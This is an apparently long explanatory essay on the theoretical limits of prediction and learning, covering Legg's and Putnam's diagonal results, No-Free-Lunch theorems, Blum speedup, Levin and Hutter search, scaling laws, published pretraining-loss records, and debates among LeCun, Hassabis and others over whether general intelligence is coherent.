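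Suppose there are seven programs, five of which print forever, and the predictor has the number five. It waits until five programs have printed enough symbols. At first, one of the other two may be among them because it prints a few symbols quickly before it stops. Once the required number of symbols exceeds what those two ever print, only the five that print forever can reach it, and the data eventually rule out those that print the wrong sequence. If the predictor had the number six instead, it would eventually wait forever for a sixth program. If it had four, it might never wait long enough for the slowest program, which could be the one producing the data.

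There is no short way to write h, because a short description would make the whole predictor short and violate the length bound. As Legg notes, h is also special information that a predictor cannot learn by observing the sequence. His proof therefore shows that the predictor exists but doesn't give a way to build it for a large n.

No finite predictor works for every n, but for any n an engineer might choose, finding the right bits would be much harder than storing them. A thousand bits is about 125 typed characters, so a predictor for n = 1,000 might fit in a few lines. Such a predictor is long only compared with the programs whose sequences it can learn.

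### The limit of proof

Someone might guess h and try to prove that the guess was right. Legg's incompleteness theorem rules this out beyond a certain n. He adapts a proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which works much like the earlier argument that no program can compute K:

1. Choose a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, in which everything provable is true. Write a program that goes through all its proofs in order.
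2. Have the program stop at the first proof that some particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and print that predictor.
3. The search program needs only the axioms, the rules, some search code and the number n. If it found a proof, the predictor it printed would have a complexity no greater than the search program's length.
4. For large n, this length is less than the bound allows for such a predictor. The program therefore never finds a proof, so none exists.

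For example, suppose the axioms, rules and search code take 900 bits. Writing n = 1,000 takes about 18 more, so any predictor the program prints has a complexity of at most 918 bits. If c is 50, the length bound requires at least 950. The gap widens as n grows, because writing n takes far fewer than n bits.

Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems and reference machines. He argues that beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

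That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which rules out only a proof that a particular program learns every sequence up to a high complexity, including those that take unimaginably long to compute. An engineer could still write such a program by chance and run it, though she could never prove that it learns all those sequences. She could also prove many useful things about other predictors. For example, a mixture of computable predictors has a provable limit on its regret relative to each of them, however many bits the mixture takes to write down.

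### A short predictor for everything quick to compute

In the same paper, Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence a computer could realistically produce. After seeing n symbols, it does the following:

1. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps.
2. It keeps the programs whose output matches all n symbols and contains at least one more.
3. It takes the first of these in a fixed order, with shorter programs first, and predicts that program's next symbol.

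The predictor learns any sequence that some program can print, provided the program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. Only finitely many programs come before that program in the order, and each one that produces a different sequence eventually disagrees with the data or stops printing. The predictor doesn't need h, because it stops waiting at a deadline. Its length is fixed, however complex the sequence.

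The time limit is very generous. For example, programs can print the binary digits of π in far fewer steps. Legg says a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, would also work. So any sequence that needs a long predictor must be practically impossible to compute.

The predictor itself is also practically impossible to run, because both the number of programs and the number of steps double with every new symbol:

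| Symbols seen | Steps for the next prediction | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 4 × 10¹² | Over an hour at a billion steps per second |
| 30 | About 5 × 10¹⁸ | Nearly 150 years at the same speed |
| 100 | About 6 × 10⁶⁰ | About 10²⁵ times the age of the universe, even at a billion billion steps per second |

It doesn't even try a 1,000-bit program until it has seen 1,000 symbols.

This result is consistent with the length bound. Putnam's construction also applies to Legg's short predictor and produces a sequence that a short program can compute. But that program has to run the predictor before printing each symbol, so it exceeds the time limit. The short predictor fails on some simple sequences, but all of them are extremely slow to compute.

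*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) covers a much larger class, the primitive-recursive predictors. Roughly, a program is *primitive-recursive* if the maximum number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Such a program always finishes, although it may take an astronomically long time. A computer can list all such predictors. Leshem's predictor introduces them one at a time, with the second joining after 1 symbol, the third after 3 and the fourth after 6, and gives more weight to those that have made fewer mistakes. On every sequence, its average error rate eventually exceeds that of any predictor on the list by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

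This guarantee is weaker than Legg's in one way, since the predictor may keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. Leshem's method works for any collection of predictors that a computer can list, provided each predictor always finishes its computation. No such list contains every computable predictor, and Leshem uses a diagonal argument to show that no computable predictor can compete with every computable predictor.

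### Why fast patterns are still hard

Legg observes that the length bound also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. If a predictor takes a thousandth of a second per symbol, the sequence that defeats it takes only slightly longer per symbol to generate. So no fast predictor can learn every sequence that can be generated quickly, and making its program longer doesn't help unless it also gets more time.

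Cryptographers design ciphers to be unlearnable in practice. With a secret 256-bit key, a short program can quickly produce a stream of bits that looks random. Legg's predictor would eventually learn the stream, but only by running an enormous number of programs. For patterns that a computer can produce in a reasonable time, the obstacle is therefore the computation needed to find them, not the length of the predictor.

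This is easy to miss in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008), which summarises the length bound and the incompleteness theorem but leaves out the short predictor. The paper concludes that there is "no hope" for a general learning algorithm that is computable, implementable and able to learn any computable data. That is correct as worded, but "any computable data" includes sequences that nobody could ever generate.

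### How this differs from No Free Lunch

The No-Free-Lunch theorems and the diagonal argument rest on different assumptions, though both can sound like proofs that no learner is universal. In the diagonal argument, Putnam and Legg describe, for each predictor, a particular sequence on which it fails. They don't average over problems or assume a prior.

The usual reply to the No-Free-Lunch theorems, that the world has patterns, therefore doesn't answer Putnam's argument. The sequence that a predictor fails on has a pattern too, since a program barely longer than the predictor can generate it. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, which is incomputable, but incomputability gives it no advantage when all sequences have equal weight.

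Some predictors still learn more than others, despite the diagonal argument. Legg's short predictor learns every computable sequence that "always guess 0" learns, and far more. Yet both are right half the time when averaged over all sequences with equal weight. The extra sequences Legg's predictor learns don't raise its average, because there are no more computable sequences than there are programs, so all the computable sequences together have zero weight.

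## Whether every learning or search method can be improved

Whether Legg's short predictor improves on "always guess 0" depends on which sequences count. The No-Free-Lunch theorems imply that no learning or search method can be improved when its score is averaged over all problems, because every method has the same average. In the eight-function example, no search finds a 1 within two steps on more than six of the functions. People nevertheless cite the theorems as proof that any method can be improved.

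The common reading probably comes from the fact that for every learner, there is a problem on which another learner does better. But when all problems have equal weight, the other learner must do correspondingly worse on the rest. It is an improvement only for someone who cares more about some problems than others.

### The best possible method for a given prior

Once someone has chosen a prior, a loss and an amount of data, a method can be improved only up to a limit. Statisticians call a method *Bayes-optimal* if no other method has a lower average loss under those choices.

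Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time, and the other lands tails 80% of the time. Somebody draws a coin, tosses it a few times and asks a learner to guess the next toss. The best strategy is to guess whichever side has come up more often, and it gives these error rates:

| Tosses seen | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 32% |
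| 3 | 26% |
| Unlimited | 20% |

After a single head, there is an 80% chance that the coin favours heads, so the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A learner that guesses heads is wrong 32% of the time, and no analysis of one toss can reduce that. More tosses can lower the error rate, but never below 20%, because the coin is random.

The general proof uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possible answer for any data the learner might see. Some guess then has the lowest expected loss, and a learner that always makes that guess does as well as possible on every set of data, and therefore also on average. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise observe that Bayes' rule determines the best conclusions once a statistician has set a prior. The best output also depends on the loss. After one head, a learner scored on its number of mistakes should guess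 heads, while one scored by log loss should give heads a probability of 0.68.

Improvement also has a limit when computing time is short. Only finitely many programs fit in a given amount of memory, so at least one of them has the best average score among those that answer in time. Such a program, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called "bounded optimal" in 1995, may be much harder to find than to run.

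All these limits depend on the prior. If the bag contained only coins that favour heads, a learner that always guessed heads would be wrong 20% of the time from the first toss, while the Bayes-optimal method for the mixed bag would start at 50%. Someone who learns more about the bag can therefore improve on a method that was optimal given what its designer believed.

### How to improve any computable predictor

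Endless improvement is a theorem if nobody fixes a prior and the predictor only has to be computable. Putnam's diagonal argument gives, for any computable predictor p, a computable sequence on which p never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. To improve p, an engineer can write a second predictor that is certain of this sequence and mix the two half and half. The usual limit on a mixture's regret then has two consequences:

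- On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss is at most one bit more than p's, because p has a weight of 1/2.
- On the sequence that defeats p, the mixture loses at most one bit in total, while p loses at least one bit on every symbol.

After a million symbols of that sequence, the mixture is at least 999,999 bits ahead. Elsewhere it is never more than one bit behind.

Suppose p always gives even odds. If ties go to 0, the sequence that defeats it is all zeros. On sequences of 20 symbols, p always loses 20 bits. The mixture loses about one bit on 20 zeros and 21 bits on each of the other 1,048,575 sequences. It loses an average of almost 21 bits over all the sequences, which is worse than p. The construction is therefore compatible with the No-Free-Lunch theorems, for the same reason as Solomonoff induction.

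The mixture is also computable, so some other sequence defeats it, and the engineer can repeat the procedure:

| Predictor | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Even odds | 000000… |
| After one improvement | 100000… |
| After two improvements | 010000… |
| After three improvements | 110000… |

A method can keep improving forever without learning even a simple pattern. Each improvement to the predictor adds one more sequence that ends in zeros. Even after a million rounds, the predictor has not learned 010101…, because this sequence eventually differs from all the added ones, and the predictor then goes back to even odds.

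Each round of half-and-half mixing also adds one bit to the loss on most sequences, so a million rounds add a million bits. The engineer can avoid this by giving each new sequence less weight than the one before, such as 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16. The total added loss then stays below one bit however many rounds there are, but the mixture needs about one more bit to learn each new sequence than it needed for the last.

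Computing time is harder to save. To predict a symbol, the first mixture must run p twice, once on the real data and once to continue the sequence that defeats p. If the program stores and reuses its results, each further round adds one more run of p, so a thousand rounds make the predictor about a thousand times slower. If it starts from scratch each time, every round doubles the work, and a thousand rounds multiply it by about 10³⁰¹. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding many such predictors drastically increases the computing time, and that the mixture still has infinite regret against another predictor of the same kind. Even a single program that carried out all the rounds would be computable, so some sequence would defeat it too.

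### No method covers all the others

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves similar results without averaging over problems. For predictors that guess 0 or 1, he uses a switch instead of a mixture. Suppose the old method always guesses 0 and the new rule alternates between 0 and 1. The improved method counts its mistakes, following the old method when the count is even and the new rule when it is odd. If either of them would eventually stop making mistakes on a sequence, the improved method eventually settles on one that does. It learns every sequence the old method learned and more, but makes some extra mistakes.

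This improvement can add infinitely many sequences at once, provided a single program can generate them all. But it never produces a best method, because the improved method can be improved in the same way. Belot quotes Putnam's conclusion that there "cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

No method learns everything that its rivals learn. Every method has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite guess, so they never both learn the same sequence. For a forecaster that gives probabilities, the twin gives 90% to whichever symbol the original considers less likely. Their forecasts always differ by at least 40 percentage points, so they cannot both approach the true probabilities.

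Belot also compares how many sequences a method learns with how many it fails to learn. If a method learns a sequence, it guesses every term correctly from some point on, so the method and the terms before that point determine the whole sequence. All possible finite beginnings can be listed as number 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the sequences the method learns can be listed too. No such list could include every infinite sequence, so any method fails to learn more sequences than it learns.

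That comparison stops working if a method may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough, because every method then learns uncountably many sequences. Belot uses a game instead. Two players take turns adding as many symbols as they like to a sequence, and the second player wins if the method fails to learn the result. She can always win by adding symbols the method guesses wrong on each turn until at least half of its guesses so far are mistakes. If the method is computable, a program can play for her, and she can win even when the final sequence has to be computable.

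In this sense failures are far more common than successes, but that doesn't mean a learner will usually fail in practice. The game gives the second player complete control over half of the turns, and few sources of data are controlled by an opponent to that extent.

Mixing also has a drawback when data are partly random. Ryabko and Hutter found a case in which a forecaster's probabilities for the next symbol gradually approach the true ones, but mixing it with another forecaster prevents this convergence. The mixture's forecasts are badly wrong infinitely often, though more and more rarely. A limit of one bit on the total additional loss does not rule this out. Belot considers a stricter standard, which requires the forecaster to approach the true probability of every event, including events in the infinite future, and shows that if a forecaster meets it, so does any mixture that gives that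 forecaster positive weight.

### Functions with no fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another is vastly faster on all but finitely many inputs. If the first takes 2ᵗ steps, the second might take only t. A third is faster than the second by the same standard, and so on without end.

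Blum's construction is another diagonal argument:

1. List all programs and give each one a time limit for every input. The limits are generous for programs early in the list and much tighter for later ones.
2. Define the function so that it disagrees at least once with any program that keeps finishing within its limit. Any program that really computes the function must therefore exceed its limit on nearly all inputs.
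3. The obvious way to compute the function is to test the programs on the list, and most of the time goes on the early ones, because their limits are so generous. A program with a table of what happens to the first hundred can skip them, which makes it much faster. A longer table makes it faster still.

The tables resemble the number h in Legg's long predictor because they hold facts that may be impossible to work out. In 1971 Blum proved that no general procedure can turn a program for a function into one that is significantly faster on nearly all inputs, so someone may know that a faster program exists and still have no systematic way to find it.

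Blum built these functions to have this property, and his theorem doesn't show that useful problems share it. Researchers now know that improvement has a limit for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training a neural network. The school method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and decades of work brought it to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

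For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. The proof gives a lower bound on the exponent but not on the constant factor, so engineers can still look for faster programs with the same exponent.

### Universal methods and their hidden constants

Several universal methods can be improved by at most a certain factor, apart from some fixed overhead.

Leonid Levin described the first of them in 1973. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a share of about 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks every answer that comes out. If some ℓ-bit program finds and checks the answer in t steps, Levin search needs at most about

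2^ℓ × t steps

The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so it is a constant factor. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors, and by that standard nobody can improve on Levin search. But if the best program is 200 bits long and takes a thousand steps, Levin search may take about 10⁶³ steps. At a billion billion steps per second, that would take more than 10²⁷ times the age of the universe.

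Hutter reduced the factor to 5 in 2002, with an algorithm for any well-defined problem. It starts with a slow program known to be correct and searches through all possible proofs for faster programs that provably do the same job within a provable time limit. Meanwhile it spends most of its time running the fastest program it has found. For any such program p, with a time limit of t(x) steps on the input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

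5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c steps

The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. On large enough inputs, the algorithm is often only about five times slower than p. However, c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A 1,000-bit proof, which would fill a couple of lines, makes c more than 10³⁰¹ steps.

Blum's functions are consistent with this result. Hutter's algorithm computes them too, so programs much faster than it must exist, but these must lack either a proof of correctness or a time limit that is quick to calculate.

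Preetum Nakkiran extended Levin's idea to learning in 2021. Nakkiran's universal learner eventually reduces its error as fast as the best learner that finishes within a given time, such as n² steps for n examples. This holds whatever the source of the data, and the universal learner takes only slightly longer. It runs the first few programs on a list, tests them on examples it has held back and keeps the best. The number of programs it tries grows very slowly with the amount of data. If this number is log₂ n, the learner tries about 20 programs with a million examples and needs about 10³⁰¹ examples to reach the thousandth program. Nakkiran describes the learner as being only of theoretical and philosophical interest.

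These results set a limit that is nearly useless in practice, because it holds only up to constants and almost everything an engineer would call progress reduces those constants. By this standard, a new method that solved a problem in one second instead of 10⁴⁵ seconds would not count as an improvement.

### Scaling laws and their floor

Researchers can also measure how fast real systems improve and try to estimate where the improvement will end. For large language models, a standard formula is the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022:

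L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L | The average loss per token, a token being a word or part of a word | |
| N | The number of adjustable numbers in the network | |
| D | The number of tokens of training text | |
| A, a | How much a limited network adds to the loss, and how fast this shrinks with size | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B, b | How much limited data add to the loss, and how fast this shrinks with more text | 410.7 and 0.28 |
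| E | The loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data | 1.69 |

The loss here uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The formula gives these losses for a network of 70 billion numbers trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and for larger versions:

| Network and data | From the network's size | From limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion numbers, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
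| Ten times as much of both | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times as much of both | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.75 |

Each row takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one above it. The first increase lowers the loss by about 0.12 and the second by only 0.06, and further growth would never bring it below 1.69.

E resembles the 20% error rate for the coins, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word an author will choose next. But researchers know the contents of the bag of coins exactly, whereas they have to estimate E by extending a curve far beyond the data. A group at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the same measurements in 2024 and got an E of about 1.82. The estimate also applies to only one kind of text and one training method. Some text that a network can't predict may follow a pattern that would take too much computation to find, as the output of a cipher does. A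 different training method could have different values for all five constants, so the formula limits only what a laboratory can gain by scaling up the same method.

Training recipes have changed a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han used fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and their largest training runs were tiny by commercial standards.

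### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods only make use of intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wants AI companies to use pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards.

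OpenAI's figures are *log-perplexities*. Log-perplexity is log loss averaged over all tokens, using natural logarithms (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In terms of the typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean), this is a rise from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that made progress in mathematics.

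Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

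A fixed recipe scaled up by the same factor every year should instead show smaller gains each year. So unless the measurements are misleading, OpenAI must have increased its computation or data much faster than before, found a better recipe, or both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply the research and unused computing power it had accumulated all at once. If that is right, the steep part of the curve may not last. Pachocki thinks that pretraining could conceivably see a rapid series of fundamental advances as soon as 2027.

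Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its measurements for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so such a change can alter the loss per token without any change in ability. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

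### Better systems with the same loss

Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, differed little in loss. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki on December 4 with the loss record of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out his comparison of loss with an index of capability:

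| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the figures by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Since each company tests its models on its own code, outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall.

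Kaplan's examples fit the theory of Bayes-optimal methods, in which the limit to improvement depends on the loss. The best possible predictor of text need not be the best possible programmer, so programming errors may keep falling after text loss reaches its minimum. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit on reducing loss forced them to improve in other ways.

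## Whether No Free Lunch rules out general intelligence

Whether one AI system is better than another depends on which tasks count, and researchers disagree about how many tasks a system must handle before it should be called general. Most people take *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean an AI that can do roughly what a human mind can do. In December 2025 two of the field's best-known researchers argued publicly about whether the idea makes sense, and the No-Free-Lunch theorems soon came up in the debate.

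### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

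Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the No-Free-Lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning, but wrote that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that a species that evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

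According to a report on Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic, and that he objected to equating "general" with "human-level".

Hassabis's concession puts the blame on finiteness, but the theorem requires a bias even of a learner with unlimited time and memory.

### A million nerve fibres

LeCun made a more mathematical case in a 2019 interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun is sure that if someone cut a child's fibres in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. His reason is that neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the scene would arrive far apart.

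If he is right, the visual cortex has a strong inductive bias, which it needs in order to learn. The whole person may be less limited, because people can write a computer program that restores the order of the fibres, even though their visual cortex couldn't. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the program could compare the signals and work out which fibres belong together.

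LeCun also argued that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible yes-or-no functions of its input. If each of the optic nerve's million fibres is either on or off, together they can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions that answer "yes" or "no" to each pattern.

Any machine can also represent only a tiny share of the possible functions. Even a computer with 10⁹⁰ bits of memory could represent at most 2^(10⁹⁰) of them. By this standard a worm, a person and the largest imaginable computer are about equally narrow, so the count is no evidence that humans are unusually specialised. Nearly all the functions they can't represent have no pattern anyway.

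In the interview, LeCun replied to a similar doubt by saying that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. For instance, the molecules of a gas might move in a strongly structured way that humans aren't wired to perceive. This is a better argument because it concerns patterns instead of noise. But people aren't wired to perceive radio waves either, and they can still describe those waves very well with Maxwell's equations.

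### The theorem as an objection to AGI

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make the fuller case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that every well-known definition fails at least one of these tests. They argue that the No-Free-Lunch theorem makes definitions covering every computable task infeasible, and that definitions covering only what humans can do are inconsistent because human abilities aren't truly general.

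The No Free Lunch theorem means that no single algorithm works best for every problem. This doesn't rule out general intelligence, because a general intelligence doesn't have to be the best at everything, just as a decathlete can win the decathlon without winning any of its ten events.

The theorem's conclusion that all algorithms tie also requires equal weight on all functions, and none of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues list has such weights. Most of them concern human or economically valuable tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments but gives simpler ones more weight, so agents get different scores. An agent can score well without mastering infinitely many environments, because the weights add up to at most one, and the environments outside some finite set together count for less than a thousandth of a point. That set may still be far too large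 for any real machine, but this would be a practical obstacle unrelated to the theorem.

Nobody in the dispute uses "general" to mean performing well on average over all functions, with each function weighted equally. A program that guessed at random would be as general as a person under that definition.

### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues also make this point in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them.

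The argument from limited energy is separate from the No-Free-Lunch theorem, which holds even for learners with unlimited energy. A shortage of energy would matter even if every problem in the world had a simple pattern.

The energy argument also assumes that a system must divide its energy equally among tasks and spend it on each one separately. A system could instead spend half its energy on the first task, a quarter on the second and so on, giving every task a fixed amount, though later tasks would get very little. More importantly, one skill can serve many tasks. Someone who learns long multiplication can multiply any two numbers of up to eight digits, which covers about 10¹⁶ problems, without learning each one separately.

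The argument is partly right. With the same resources, the best specialist is at least as good at its task as the best generalist, because an engineer who cares about only that task could always use the generalist's design. But this doesn't show how large the specialist's advantage is. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a system designed to predict the shapes of proteins, and conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. AlphaFold shows how much a specialist can achieve, but not what a general system with the same resources would have done. LeCun and Manyika (2026) likewise describe the models that work well for proteins as specialised, but note a hope that later models will be more generic.

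Goldfeder and colleagues report evidence that training a system on one task can harm its performance on another when the two compete for the network's capacity, but can help when they share structure. They also allow that a general system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one, as some large AI models already do. A single machine that could both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry would then be compatible with their argument, and it would be rather like Minsky's society of agents.

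Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument about planning. In the worst case, finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal can take impossibly long, even when the problem has a short description. Pointing out that the world has patterns answers the No-Free-Lunch theorem but not this argument. Still, they accept that planning is often possible in practice. The limit rules out a planner that is fast on every problem, but it leaves room for one that is fast on most problems people meet.

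### Computing anything and learning anything

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they don't find obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Hassabis's reasoning also has a gap, because a machine that can run any program may not be able to learn every pattern.

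A laptop with enough memory can run any program, but it learns nothing until someone installs learning software. For every computable pattern, some setting of a large network's connections may reproduce it, but a learner has to find that setting from examples. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a learner that can choose any program will always have one that fits the data, but nothing guarantees that the one it chooses will work on new cases unless the learner's bias suits the problem.

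Sometimes a learner can't gather enough data to learn a rule, even a computable one. Suppose a lamp is wired to 30 switches, and a coin flip decided whether it lights for each setting of the switches. The rule is computable, because a program could store the whole table. But no setting gives any information about another, so a learner would have to try all of them, about a billion, which would take 34 years at one per second. With 60 switches, it would take about 37 billion years. In other cases, as with a good cipher, the learner has enough data but too little time to find the pattern.

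Putnam's diagonal argument shows that for every computable learner there is a computable sequence it never learns, even with unlimited time, memory and data. If the brain is a kind of Turing machine, as Hassabis says, the argument applies to the brain too. His claim is therefore false if it means that one fixed learner could learn every computable pattern, but true if it means that someone could set up the architecture to compute any of them. Something close to the first reading is also true, since Legg's short predictor learns every sequence that a computer could realistically produce, though only with an absurd amount of computation.

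Defenders of AGI sometimes make a similar inference from the claim that neural networks can approximate any function of a certain kind, or that a computer can simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject this inference for another reason. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that no model can capture systems as complex as human beings, and that machines will never manage in open-ended environments where the past is a poor guide. People do manage in such environments, at least some of the time, so Landgrebe and Smith have to explain why a machine couldn't do so without simulating a person.

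What people have learned and built is better evidence for Hassabis's view. It comes from the problems people meet in this world, and it doesn't depend on whether brains are Turing machines.

### Whether AGI is relative

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that nobody can meaningfully call a system an AGI without specifying the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar cites the No-Free-Lunch theorem in support, but the main proofs don't use it. One considers an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. Another shows that an agent's lowest possible average, over all possible weights, is its score on its worst task.

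Both results are correct, but they apply to any ability that varies with circumstances. A car is fast on a road and slow in a swamp, but people still find it useful to call some cars fast.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can stop a system from being an AGI. The proof doesn't support this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose an AGI must succeed on 95% of tasks, and a system fails on only 1%. The system would still be an AGI unless about 4% of the weight moved onto tasks it fails, so moving 0.1% wouldn't be enough.

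The paper also shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. This wouldn't prevent an agent from being one, or someone from proving that a particular agent is one.

### Superintelligence as a free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2017 that superintelligence, an AI that would make humans seem like children, is impossible. In the essay, since updated for his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than anything now living there. It would have to hunt better than a pack of orcas and multiply faster than bacteria. Such a creature is easy to define but impossible to build, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a single mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination.

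Hoel does not rely on the theorem, because it covers all possible problems, however likely they are. He proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle": adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others, so specialists outcompete generalists. This avoids the disputed assumption of weighting all problems equally, but the principle is not proved as the theorem is, so it needs evidence. Hoel cites a study in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. He has since acknowledged that single AI agents can now do well at many tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

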